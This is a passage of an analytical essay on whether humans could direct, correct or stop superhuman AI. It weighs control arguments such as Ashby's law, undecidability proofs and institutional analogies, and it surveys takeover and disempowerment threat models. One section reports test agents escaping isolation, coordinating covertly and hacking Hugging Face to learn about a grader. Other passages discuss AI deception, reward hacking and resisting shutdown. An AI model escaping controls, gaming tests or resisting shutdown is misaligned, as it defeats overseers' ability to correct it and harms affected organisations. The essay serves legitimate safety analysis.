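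Greater skill could therefore matter far more when a system needs to persuade one well-placed person than when it is trying to win an election. The experiments are least informative about persuading such a person, because they measure average effects on strangers with little at stake. An engineer with training, colleagues to consult and a rule against acting alone may be much harder to persuade than a survey participant.

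## Whether the less capable can control the more capable

The fourth premise is that humans could not control a system with a large enough lead in science, strategy and persuasion. This does not follow directly from the other three, because people often have some control over others more capable than themselves. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive who understands the business far better than they do, and a patient can refuse an operation without knowing anything about surgery.

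### Directing, correcting and stopping

Control includes three abilities, and people can have one without the others:

- **Directing** a system means getting it to do what one wants in the first place.
- **Correcting** it means noticing that it is doing something else and changing its behaviour.
- **Stopping** it means ending its activity and keeping it from starting again.

An archer directs an arrow but can't correct or stop it once it has left the bow. A visitor to a foreign city may not know whether a taxi driver has chosen a good route, and so can't correct the driver, but can still get out.

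Directing, correcting and stopping a system require different amounts of understanding. To direct it, people have to specify what they want, and the system has to pursue it. To correct it, they have to recognise its mistakes, which gets harder as its work goes beyond what they can check. But someone who understands nothing about its plans can stop it by cutting the power, provided they can reach the switch and the system isn't also running somewhere else.

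Humans have to stop an AI system in time, because switching it off after it has released a virus doesn't stop the virus from spreading. Switching a system off can also be harmful. If a hospital runs all its equipment through one AI system, the staff can't switch it off without endangering patients, even if the switch works.

Loss of control means losing all three abilities with no easy way of getting them back. A developer whose systems often ignore instructions has not lost control in this sense if it can always stop them before they do serious damage. The fourth premise therefore depends mainly on whether humans could stop a superhuman system in time. Evidence that they couldn't direct it is relevant but not enough to establish the premise.

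### Capability and power

A system that could outwit anyone would still need some way of acting on the world. Narayanan and Kapoor base their case about control on this difference between capability and power. Hanson's 2008 objection also concerned this difference. *AI as Normal Technology* divides the feared sequence into two steps: AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and that power leads to a loss of control.

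People could try to keep capable AI systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, or they could try to align the systems that have it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they put little trust in alignment and want to limit the power that AI systems gain. In their view, people who fear superintelligence concentrate on alignment because they are pessimistic about keeping power from capable systems.

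Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary commercial caution to provide much of this control. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

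The weakness of this argument is that a system that behaves well to gain trust would pass every such test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. Those are real advantages, but they don't settle the fourth premise, which concerns whether such methods would be enough against a system much more capable than its examiners.

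Another reply is that a capable system could gain power, for example through hacking or persuasion, so people don't fully control how much power it has. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power is still valid, because the system would have to defeat particular defences, which people can strengthen with AI of their own. But the distinction doesn't show that those defences would work. People might also gradually hand over power to AI systems because the systems are useful.

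Narayanan and Kapoor have become less confident about control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They use "control" to mean measures outside the system, such as limits on its access, and "alignment" to mean changes to the system itself. They argued that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it could not overcome them by improving its own design. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it "deeply wrong" to think that controlling AI requires no technical breakthroughs.

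A year later, after AI agents had broken into several organisations, Kapoor and Narayanan published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They now say that control is not a solved problem and will keep pace with capability only if companies invest enough in it. They also admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. The last admission matters a great deal for their original argument that systems become dangerous mainly when people deploy them, because a system under test is supposed to have hardly any power but may be able to get some.

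### Ashby's law

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), stated a general limit on control in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). It is known as the law of requisite variety:

uncertainty in outcomes ≥ uncertainty in disturbances − variety of the regulator's responses

All three quantities are in bits. Suppose a machine picks a number from 0 to 7 at random, which gives 3 bits of uncertainty. An overseer sees the number and adds a correction, and the total starts again from 0 after 7. An overseer who can add any number from 0 to 7 can always bring the total to 0. One who can add only 0 or 4 has 1 bit of variety, so at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits of uncertainty remain, and the overseer can at best limit the total to four values.

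The law seems to be bad news for people who want to control a superhuman system, because overseers with fewer responses than the system has plans can't hold the outcome to a single value. If the system has a million equally likely plans, or about 20 bits, and its overseers have 1,000 responses, or about 10 bits, then at least 10 bits of uncertainty remain, or about 1,000 different outcomes.

But the law applies only if each response, taken by itself, leads to a different outcome for every disturbance. An off-switch breaks this condition, because a computer without power does nothing, however many plans it had. Similarly, if the overseer has a button that sets the total to 0 whatever number the machine picked, pressing it removes all the uncertainty, even though a single button offers no variety.

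People also rarely need one exact outcome. If all 1,000 remaining outcomes are acceptable, the overseers have as much control as they want. Ashby's law therefore limits how precisely a simpler party can direct a more complicated one, but it doesn't show that the simpler party can't stop the other.

An off-switch works only if switching the system off leads to the same outcome whatever the system has already done. This is no longer true once the system has copied itself elsewhere or started something that continues without it. People also need to know when to press the switch, unless they leave the system off all the time.

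### Whether a program can detect harm

Could a computer program decide when to press it? Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, argue that no program could do this reliably. They define a superintelligent machine as containable if some strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and otherwise lets it act. Their proof goes as follows:

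1. Suppose that a perfect checker exists. Given any program and any input, it always says correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program and write a new one that runs it and then, if it ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when the original program finishes.
4. The checker could therefore tell us whether any program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

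Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) give a more intuitive version in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. If a perfect checker existed, someone could build an AI that ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted. Rice's theorem extends this reasoning to almost any behaviour that some programs show and others don't. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also draws on this theorem.

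The proof is correct, but it doesn't support the fourth premise well. It applies to programs regardless of how intelligent they are, including spreadsheets and phone apps, so it can't show that more capable systems are harder to control. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves say that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee that they are safe.

The checker in the proof also has to give a correct answer every time. The proof doesn't rule out a more cautious checker that approves only the programs it can prove harmless and blocks all the others. Such a checker would never let a harmful program through, though it would also block many harmless ones.

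The proof also does not rule out verifying a particular design. No general method can decide whether a program will finish, but some programs clearly will, such as one that prints a single word and then stops. Engineers already prove that some programs behave correctly, including programs used in train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such proofs cover only very restricted programs. They say that to help with epidemics or climate change, a superintelligence would need powerful sensors, the state of the world as its input and the ability to imitate any other program.

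Nobody could predict everything a superhuman AI would do, but a proof of safety doesn't always require this. For example, the developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, have proved that it stops programs from changing memory they have no permission to change. The proof holds whatever those programs do, so the developers didn't have to predict what any program would compute. It does assume that the hardware works as specified.

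Melo and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI. A second program, which they call a judge, checks each output and replaces any bad one with a safe default, so the combined system always meets the judge's standard. This works only if the AI system always finishes its calculation. An agent that keeps going until it decides it is done may never finish, so they would limit how many steps it can take. That limit would make the agent less useful for long tasks, which MIRI says are the reason developers will build agents.

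Testing every possible input could in principle replace a proof for a system with a fixed input size, but even a 100-bit input, about a dozen characters, has far too many possible values to check.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody can define harm precisely enough for a judge to check. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this problem by treating harm as a single command that a program either runs or doesn't. Engineers might prove that a system can't send anything over the internet, but they couldn't prove in the same way that a drug it designed is safe. Melo and colleagues accept that defining the judge is the main practical obstacle.

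Alfonseca and colleagues compare the search for harmful programs to the search for "busy beavers", programs that write the most symbols possible for their size before stopping. No general method identifies them. In 2016 even the five-state case was unsettled, because nobody could tell whether about 40 programs with five internal states would ever stop. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled that case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. So people can sometimes answer particular questions when no method answers all of them. But a modern AI system is far larger than a five-state program, and nobody knows how to prove much about its behaviour.

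### Owners, governments and babies

Owners who hire a manager who knows more than they do face what economists call a principal-agent problem. Bostrom described controlling a superintelligence in the same terms. Owners keep some control because they can dismiss managers, have auditors inspect the accounts and ask courts to enforce their decisions. They don't have to outwit a dismissed manager who refuses to leave the building, because they can call the police. Managers also have careers to protect, and other people can usually do their jobs.

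This control often fails. Enron's managers hid huge debts from shareholders for years before the company collapsed in 2001. The shareholders lost their money, but the courts and the rest of the economy survived, so society could punish the managers and tighten the rules. A failure to control an AI system might leave no one able to do that.

Some of the owners' advantages would carry over to AI. Developers can replace one system with another. Unlike a company's board, they can also run copies of a system through thousands of invented situations, much as KataGo's attackers practised against a fixed copy. But an AI system may not care about a salary or a career. Owners also rely on police who can overpower any manager, whereas the fourth premise concerns systems that might be able to defeat the police.

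Governments regulate firms that understand their own industries much better than officials do. A regulator didn't have to know how to build a self-driving car to revoke Cruise's licence. Firms depend on the state to enforce their contracts and protect their property, and their offices and staff are in places that officials can reach. An AI system that runs in a few large data centres is in a similar position, since a government can find the buildings and cut off their electricity. The government would lose this power if the system could run on computers that officials couldn't find, or if the government had come to depend on the system.

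The English East India Company shows how far a firm can grow before a state brings it under control. By the early nineteenth century its army was about twice the size of Britain's own, and it ruled much of India. But its directors and their fortunes were in London, and it needed Parliament to renew its charter. Parliament gradually restricted it and took over its territories in 1858. The people of India had no such leverage and couldn't control the company. Parliament's control depended on the company's ties to Britain, and an AI system would be easier to control if it had similar ties to the people trying to do so.

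In 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He suggested that developers try to give AI systems something like maternal instincts.

A baby can direct its parents a little and correct them by crying, but it can't stop them from doing anything. It is safe mainly because they care about it. In AI terms, the parents are aligned with the baby, but the baby has very little control over them. Natural selection made parents care because genes spread through surviving children, though some parents still neglect or harm their children. Hinton's proposal to instil such care in AI could make a superhuman system safe, but developers would have to know how to do this and check that they had succeeded.

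Owners and governments are therefore the better evidence about control. They show that less knowledgeable people can control more knowledgeable ones if they hold something the others need, or can call on someone strong enough to enforce their decisions. However, everyone in these cases is human, so the gaps in ability are fairly small, and we can't tell from them how large a gap could get before such control failed.

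### The break-in at Hugging Face

More direct evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

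The agents were supposed to work separately, but The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that they found a way to communicate, divided up the work and shared their discoveries. Some of the tasks were practically impossible to complete as intended, and agents began looking for other ways to satisfy the test. One of them wrote, "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

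OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigate its agents' hack of Hugging Face for six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. According to MINT Research's summary of their findings in *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), about 1,200 agents were involved, and they broke into Hugging Face to find out about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran.

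The damage was limited. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* describes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of the agents' attempts failed, but the agents gained administrative access to some of the company's systems and read some of its source code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or data. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently related to the tests.

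OpenAI had plenty of warning before the Hugging Face break-in. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the agent behaviour that led to it appeared more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. Monitoring programs that read the agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, according to MINT Research, but OpenAI was not running them during the tests.

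Hugging Face cut off the agents' access before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

### Whether control failed or recovered

One reading is that control failed long before any AI system was generally more capable than people. The agents' attempts mostly failed, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the agents as incompetent at hiding their traces. OpenAI had designed the tests, owned the computers and could read the agents' reasoning, but it still didn't notice in time. A system that was good at hiding would presumably be much harder to catch.

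This reading is right about how control can fail, but the incident is weaker evidence than it looks for the fourth premise, that humans could not control a superhuman system even if they tried. OpenAI had tools that would probably have revealed the problem and didn't use them. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that known methods would have prevented the break-in. The incident shows that a leading company may fail to use the controls it has, which is a serious danger in itself. It reveals little about how well those methods would work against a more capable system.

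The other reading is that people regained control. They stopped the agents within days, the harm was small, and OpenAI published a long technical report. Kapoor and Narayanan see this as support for their view that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still far from causing serious harm. The recovery also fits their emphasis on defences outside the AI system, since the organisation the agents targeted was the first to cut them off, and it had no control over how OpenAI had trained them.

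By the definition used here, the incident was not a loss of control, because people recovered control quite easily. They failed to direct the agents, and failed for weeks to correct them, but they were able to stop them. This was not a hard case, though, because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers and seem to have been trying to do well in a test, which gave them little reason to keep running once it was over. An agent with a long-term goal would have more reason to resist being stopped, and a more capable agent would have more ways to resist.

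OpenAI's later actions support both readings. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause training of its most capable models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. So two months after the break-in, the company could still stop its systems, but it had not yet corrected the behaviour that made it stop them.

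The pauses were also voluntary. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish as much detail about the July incident as it did. A company that pauses loses time to its competitors, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have since called for AI development to slow down. How long people can stop such systems may therefore depend partly on whether companies and governments are willing to do so when it puts them at a disadvantage.

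## Which accounts of loss of control need a difference in kind

People use "loss of control" for very different outcomes, from a superintelligence that kills everyone to a slow decline in which every AI system does what its owner asks. Some accounts depend on all four premises of the argument about superhuman AI, while others could be right even if AI never became much more capable than people. Refuting the third premise, that superhuman AI would differ in kind from human ability, may therefore rebut only some of these accounts.

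### The first critical try

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by MIRI's technical governance team, defines loss of control as an outcome in which AI "disempowers humanity in pursuit of goals not aligned with our collective interests". The team expects this to end in human extinction and considers it the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. MIRI's essay and Yudkowsky and Soares's book reach the same conclusion. MIRI says it wrote the essay independently of the book.

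MIRI argues that a superintelligence could kill people without hating them. People need air, water, food and sunlight, which the system could use for its own goals. People could also build a second superintelligence with different goals, which would give the first a reason to get rid of them. Even a system with nothing to fear from people might build machinery so fast that waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months.

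An economist might object that a superintelligence would do better to trade with people. By the law of comparative advantage, even someone better at everything can gain from trade. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still gains by paying the assistant to type, because it frees her for legal work. MIRI replies that the law doesn't help a weaker party when the stronger one would gain more by force, much as people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars.

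MIRI also argues that developers must succeed on the "first critical try". Good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence of how a system would act if it could really take over. MIRI compares relying on such evidence to testing whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Developers can therefore find out how a system would act only by giving it a real chance to take over. If it does, they can't learn from the failure and try again, as engineers usually do.

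Christiano agreed in 2022 that developers have to succeed on the first critical try, but he argued that they can still learn from earlier experiments and failures. For example, they can train a weak system to deceive them and see which methods expose it. How useful such experiments are depends largely on the gap between the last system that could not take over and the first that could. Lessons from the weaker system probably still apply if the gap is small, but they may not if the new system differs in kind from everything before it.

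Carlsmith questions another assumption, which he finds in a "classic strand" of writing about alignment, that nobody could contain a superintelligence's pursuit of its long-term goals. If that were true, those goals would have to be exactly right. He thinks it would probably help to limit what a system can do and to give it rules of conduct, such as not lying, that restrain how it pursues its goals. MIRI answers that developers have no reliable way to instil such rules or check that a system has them. That is a serious difficulty with present training methods, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be uncontainable if those methods improved.

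### A decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book, Bostrom asks whether one project could gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. If a misaligned superintelligence had such an advantage, it could determine the future by itself, and nobody could take back control.

Whether a project could get that far ahead depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate and one is six months ahead. If some measure of capability doubles every year, the leader scores about 1.4 times as high as its rival. If it doubles every week, the leader scores about 67 million times as high. Bostrom therefore expected that a very fast rise to superintelligence would leave one project dominant, while a slow rise would leave several of similar strength.

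His account uses all four premises, and it needs an especially large difference in kind, because the leading system has to defeat everyone else's AI as well as unaided people.

Hanson replied that progress usually consists of many small improvements, which competitors buy, copy or discover for themselves, so one project would find it very hard to outgrow the rest of the world combined. This objection is strong as long as improvements spread, but weaker if companies keep their best systems to themselves, as OpenAI did with the model behind its mathematical manuscripts of October 2026.

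### Superior ability without a sharp break

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) worry that AI agents could free themselves from human control, perhaps irreversibly. To do so, an agent needs intelligence, goals that conflict with people's, and affordances (ways of acting on the world).

Bengio and colleagues think that superintelligent agents would be extremely dangerous, but they expect the risk to rise steadily as abilities such as hacking and persuasion improve, rather than to begin at one definite moment. An agent might keep a bargain with people while it was unsure of winning a conflict, then break the bargain once its abilities had grown enough. This scenario requires superior ability, but the agent can gain that ability gradually.

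Barak and Edelman would answer that people will have capable AI to defend them. Bengio and colleagues reply that some attacks are much easier to carry out than to stop. If a hostile system released a new virus, equally capable friendly systems might design a vaccine quickly, but testing and manufacturing it would still take months or years. These delays would hold back the defenders more than the attacker. However, the attacker would first have to get the virus made unnoticed, and people can make that harder.

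Critics can also ask whether AI systems have the traits this account requires. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight such traits. Three of the researchers judged whether each study measured the trait it claimed to, whether it covered the whole trait, and whether its results applied outside the laboratory.

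| Trait | Assessment of the evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Strategic deception, reward hacking (gaming the measure of success), self-preservation, persuasion, agency, goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits only the training situation) | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative, because the two studies disagree |
| Situational awareness (a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible |

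Their overall verdict on loss of control to power-seeking AI was also "weakly plausible", which describes the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. No study scored highly on how well its findings apply outside the laboratory. The studies cover only systems available by mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to the agents of 2026. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous traits realistically, because a realistic test could be dangerous.

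### Many systems at once

Carlsmith says an AI system has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended, for example by resisting shutdown or taking resources without permission. A loss of control occurs when people and better-behaved AI systems fail to correct this behaviour, and it reaches such a scale that rogue systems become the dominant actors on Earth and humans end up sidelined or dead.

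The rogue systems need not work together for humans to lose control. They could have different goals and fight or trade with one another. Carlsmith answers people who expect a balance of power among AI systems to protect humanity by noting that humans became the dominant species without any single group coordinating the takeover. His critics can reply that people could set well-behaved systems to watch the others, and that rogue systems that don't cooperate are easier to catch one by one. That could work if most systems are well behaved, but a balance of power among rogue systems gives humans no protection.

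Carlsmith also places scenarios on a spectrum according to how much power people hand over voluntarily. At one end, a system confined to a laboratory escapes and takes over. At the other, AI systems already run the companies, courts and armies when they go rogue. The laboratory system would need enormous ability to take over, while one that already commanded an army might need little more than a human general has. Carlsmith's essay is about superintelligence, but his definition of loss of control would also apply to less capable systems with more power.

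Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, went further in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He argued that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity, by which he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing all humans, if there were enough of them and they all set out to do so. He reasoned that training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. For example, if training took 10³⁰ operations and each copy needed 10¹⁴ operations a second, the computing power used for training could run about 317 million copies for a year.

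This argument doesn't need abilities above the human level, let alone a difference in kind, because it could hold even if humans were as capable as the copies and outnumbered them. It does need the copies to share a goal or cooperate, and humans to be unable to stop them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power is the best reply. Hundreds of millions of AI copies in somebody else's data centres have no land, factories or weapons, and the owner can cut off their electricity. Karnofsky, however, expected the copies to gather money, recruit human allies and set up computers where the authorities could not easily reach them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated, but there were only about 1,200 of them and people soon stopped them.

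### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes humans losing influence over the economy, culture and governments until they can no longer meaningfully command resources or affect outcomes. This loss of control is effectively irreversible, and it involves no attack or sudden jump in AI ability.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Around 60 per cent of US output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending, much of it from wages, makes up around 70 per cent of output. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI does this work more cheaply, companies and governments have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes.

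Trying to solve one part of the problem can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they then depend on a government that no longer needs them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also use some of the money to influence politicians and public opinion.

An AI system could replace an accountant without being superhuman, by doing average work at a tenth of the cost. But Kulveit and colleagues do make the demanding assumption that AI eventually outcompetes people in almost every role, including decision-making and companionship. In their account, humans could lose control even if every system had a working off-switch, because no company or country would be willing to switch off its own and fall behind its rivals.

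Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse but none that restrains it, even though societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. He cites an argument from the history of military technology that an invention creates possibilities, but people decide whether to pursue them.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect economic, political and cultural pressures to overcome it. Jedlička is right that they need to explain better why people would fail to organise, especially early on, when strikes and elections would still be effective. But his alternative isn't very reassuring, because he expects the prospect of advanced AI to provoke serious social conflict.

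Some people would not call gradual disempowerment a loss of control. Carlsmith excludes voluntary transfers of power, however badly they turn out. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) counts gradual disempowerment as an accidental loss of control, as opposed to an adversarial one, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control without AI gaining it, because enough disruption could leave nobody in charge. This seems right, so humans could lose control even if AI could never rule the world.

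### Dangerous knowledge, whoever uses it

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) thinks that the debate pays too much attention to whether AI systems will go rogue. He thinks the danger lies in the power that superintelligence gives to whoever directs it, human or machine, and that loss of control to a rogue system is only one way that power could cause a catastrophe.

His argument depends on whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill most or all of humanity. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that such technologies exist, and nobody knows whether it is true. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Some scientists who were working towards them have publicly stopped because of the danger.

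If such a recipe exists, somebody may want to use it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including some trained scientists, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse. Its chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people, according to Nielsen, but fell far short of what the leaders wanted. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

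Developers could train their systems to refuse harmful requests, but Nielsen doubts that this would last, because others can remove the safeguards or build systems without them. He even thinks alignment research may increase the danger by making powerful AI easier to sell. Research that makes a system obey its user would not stop a user who wants a catastrophe, though research on refusal would still help while few people could get a system without safeguards.

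Nielsen himself presents what he considers the best sceptical reply, which is that societies usually deal with the dangers of a technology as they appear. They could restrict laboratory equipment, screen orders for dangerous genetic material, rely on the police and intelligence services, and use AI for defence. He accepts that this approach has worked for thousands of inventions and will keep working in the short term. But he worries that AI could produce dangerous discoveries faster than institutions can respond, and that some weapons may have no good defence.

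Nielsen assumes superhuman AI throughout and expects a sudden jump in what individuals can do, but his central point depends on neither. If a modestly capable system could help a small group find a recipe for ruin, the danger would exist even if people controlled the system perfectly.

### Official and company definitions

Official definitions of loss of control don't mention how intelligent the AI has to be. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which experts wrote for governments, defined it as AI coming to operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes this alongside the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

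*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds significant differences between the two definitions. The European definition does not address whether people can regain control, so it could cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which the International Report's definition excludes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that abilities that could undermine human control have improved in tests, but that there is too little evidence to determine whether and how they would develop into a real loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August, repeats that report's judgement that current abilities are not sufficient for loss of control. Both treat the risk as something to measure ability by ability, much as Bengio and colleagues do, and neither depends on a difference in kind.

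Companies have used similar thresholds. According to MIRI's essay, Anthropic associated one of its higher safety levels with AI that could clearly copy itself, accumulate resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely. A system could do all that by hiding well, without being able to defeat humanity. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Someone can support that without accepting the third premise, because slower progress gives people more time to test systems and prepare defences, whether the danger comes from one overwhelming system or many ordinary ones.

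### What refuting the difference in kind would change

The table shows which of the four premises each account needs, leaving aside further assumptions such as misalignment.

| Account | Abilities far above the human level | Such abilities bring far greater command over outcomes | Difference in kind | Humans could not control the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI; Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
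| Bostrom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bengio and colleagues | Yes, in some fields | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carlsmith | Less so if people hand over power | Less so if people hand over power | No | Yes, for many systems together |
| Karnofsky | No | No | No | Yes, for many systems together |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Nielsen | Assumed, but not essential | In science, but not essential | No | No |

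If someone showed that AI's abilities could not differ in kind from those of humans, this would weaken the case made by MIRI and by Yudkowsky and Soares the most. They could no longer be so confident of extinction, because people might be able to resist, and a system that faced a damaging fight might prefer to trade. But developers would still have trouble judging a system's goals from its behaviour in tests.

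Bostrom could no longer argue that a system might dominate the world through ability alone. A system could still gain a decisive strategic advantage if it controlled most of the world's computing power or a large country's weapons, but people would have to give it those things or fail to stop it from taking them.

Without a difference in kind, the dangers that Carlsmith and Bengio et al. describe would remain, but AI systems would depend more on human mistakes to gain control. Limits on access would be more likely to work, and decisions about whether to put AI in charge of armies or infrastructure would matter more.

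Karnofsky's argument would be unaffected, since the AI systems he describes are no more capable than people. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would also be unaffected, because they already assume gradual progress. The institutions Nielsen discusses would probably have more time to respond to each new danger, but extra time would help little against a weapon that is easy to make and impossible to defend against.
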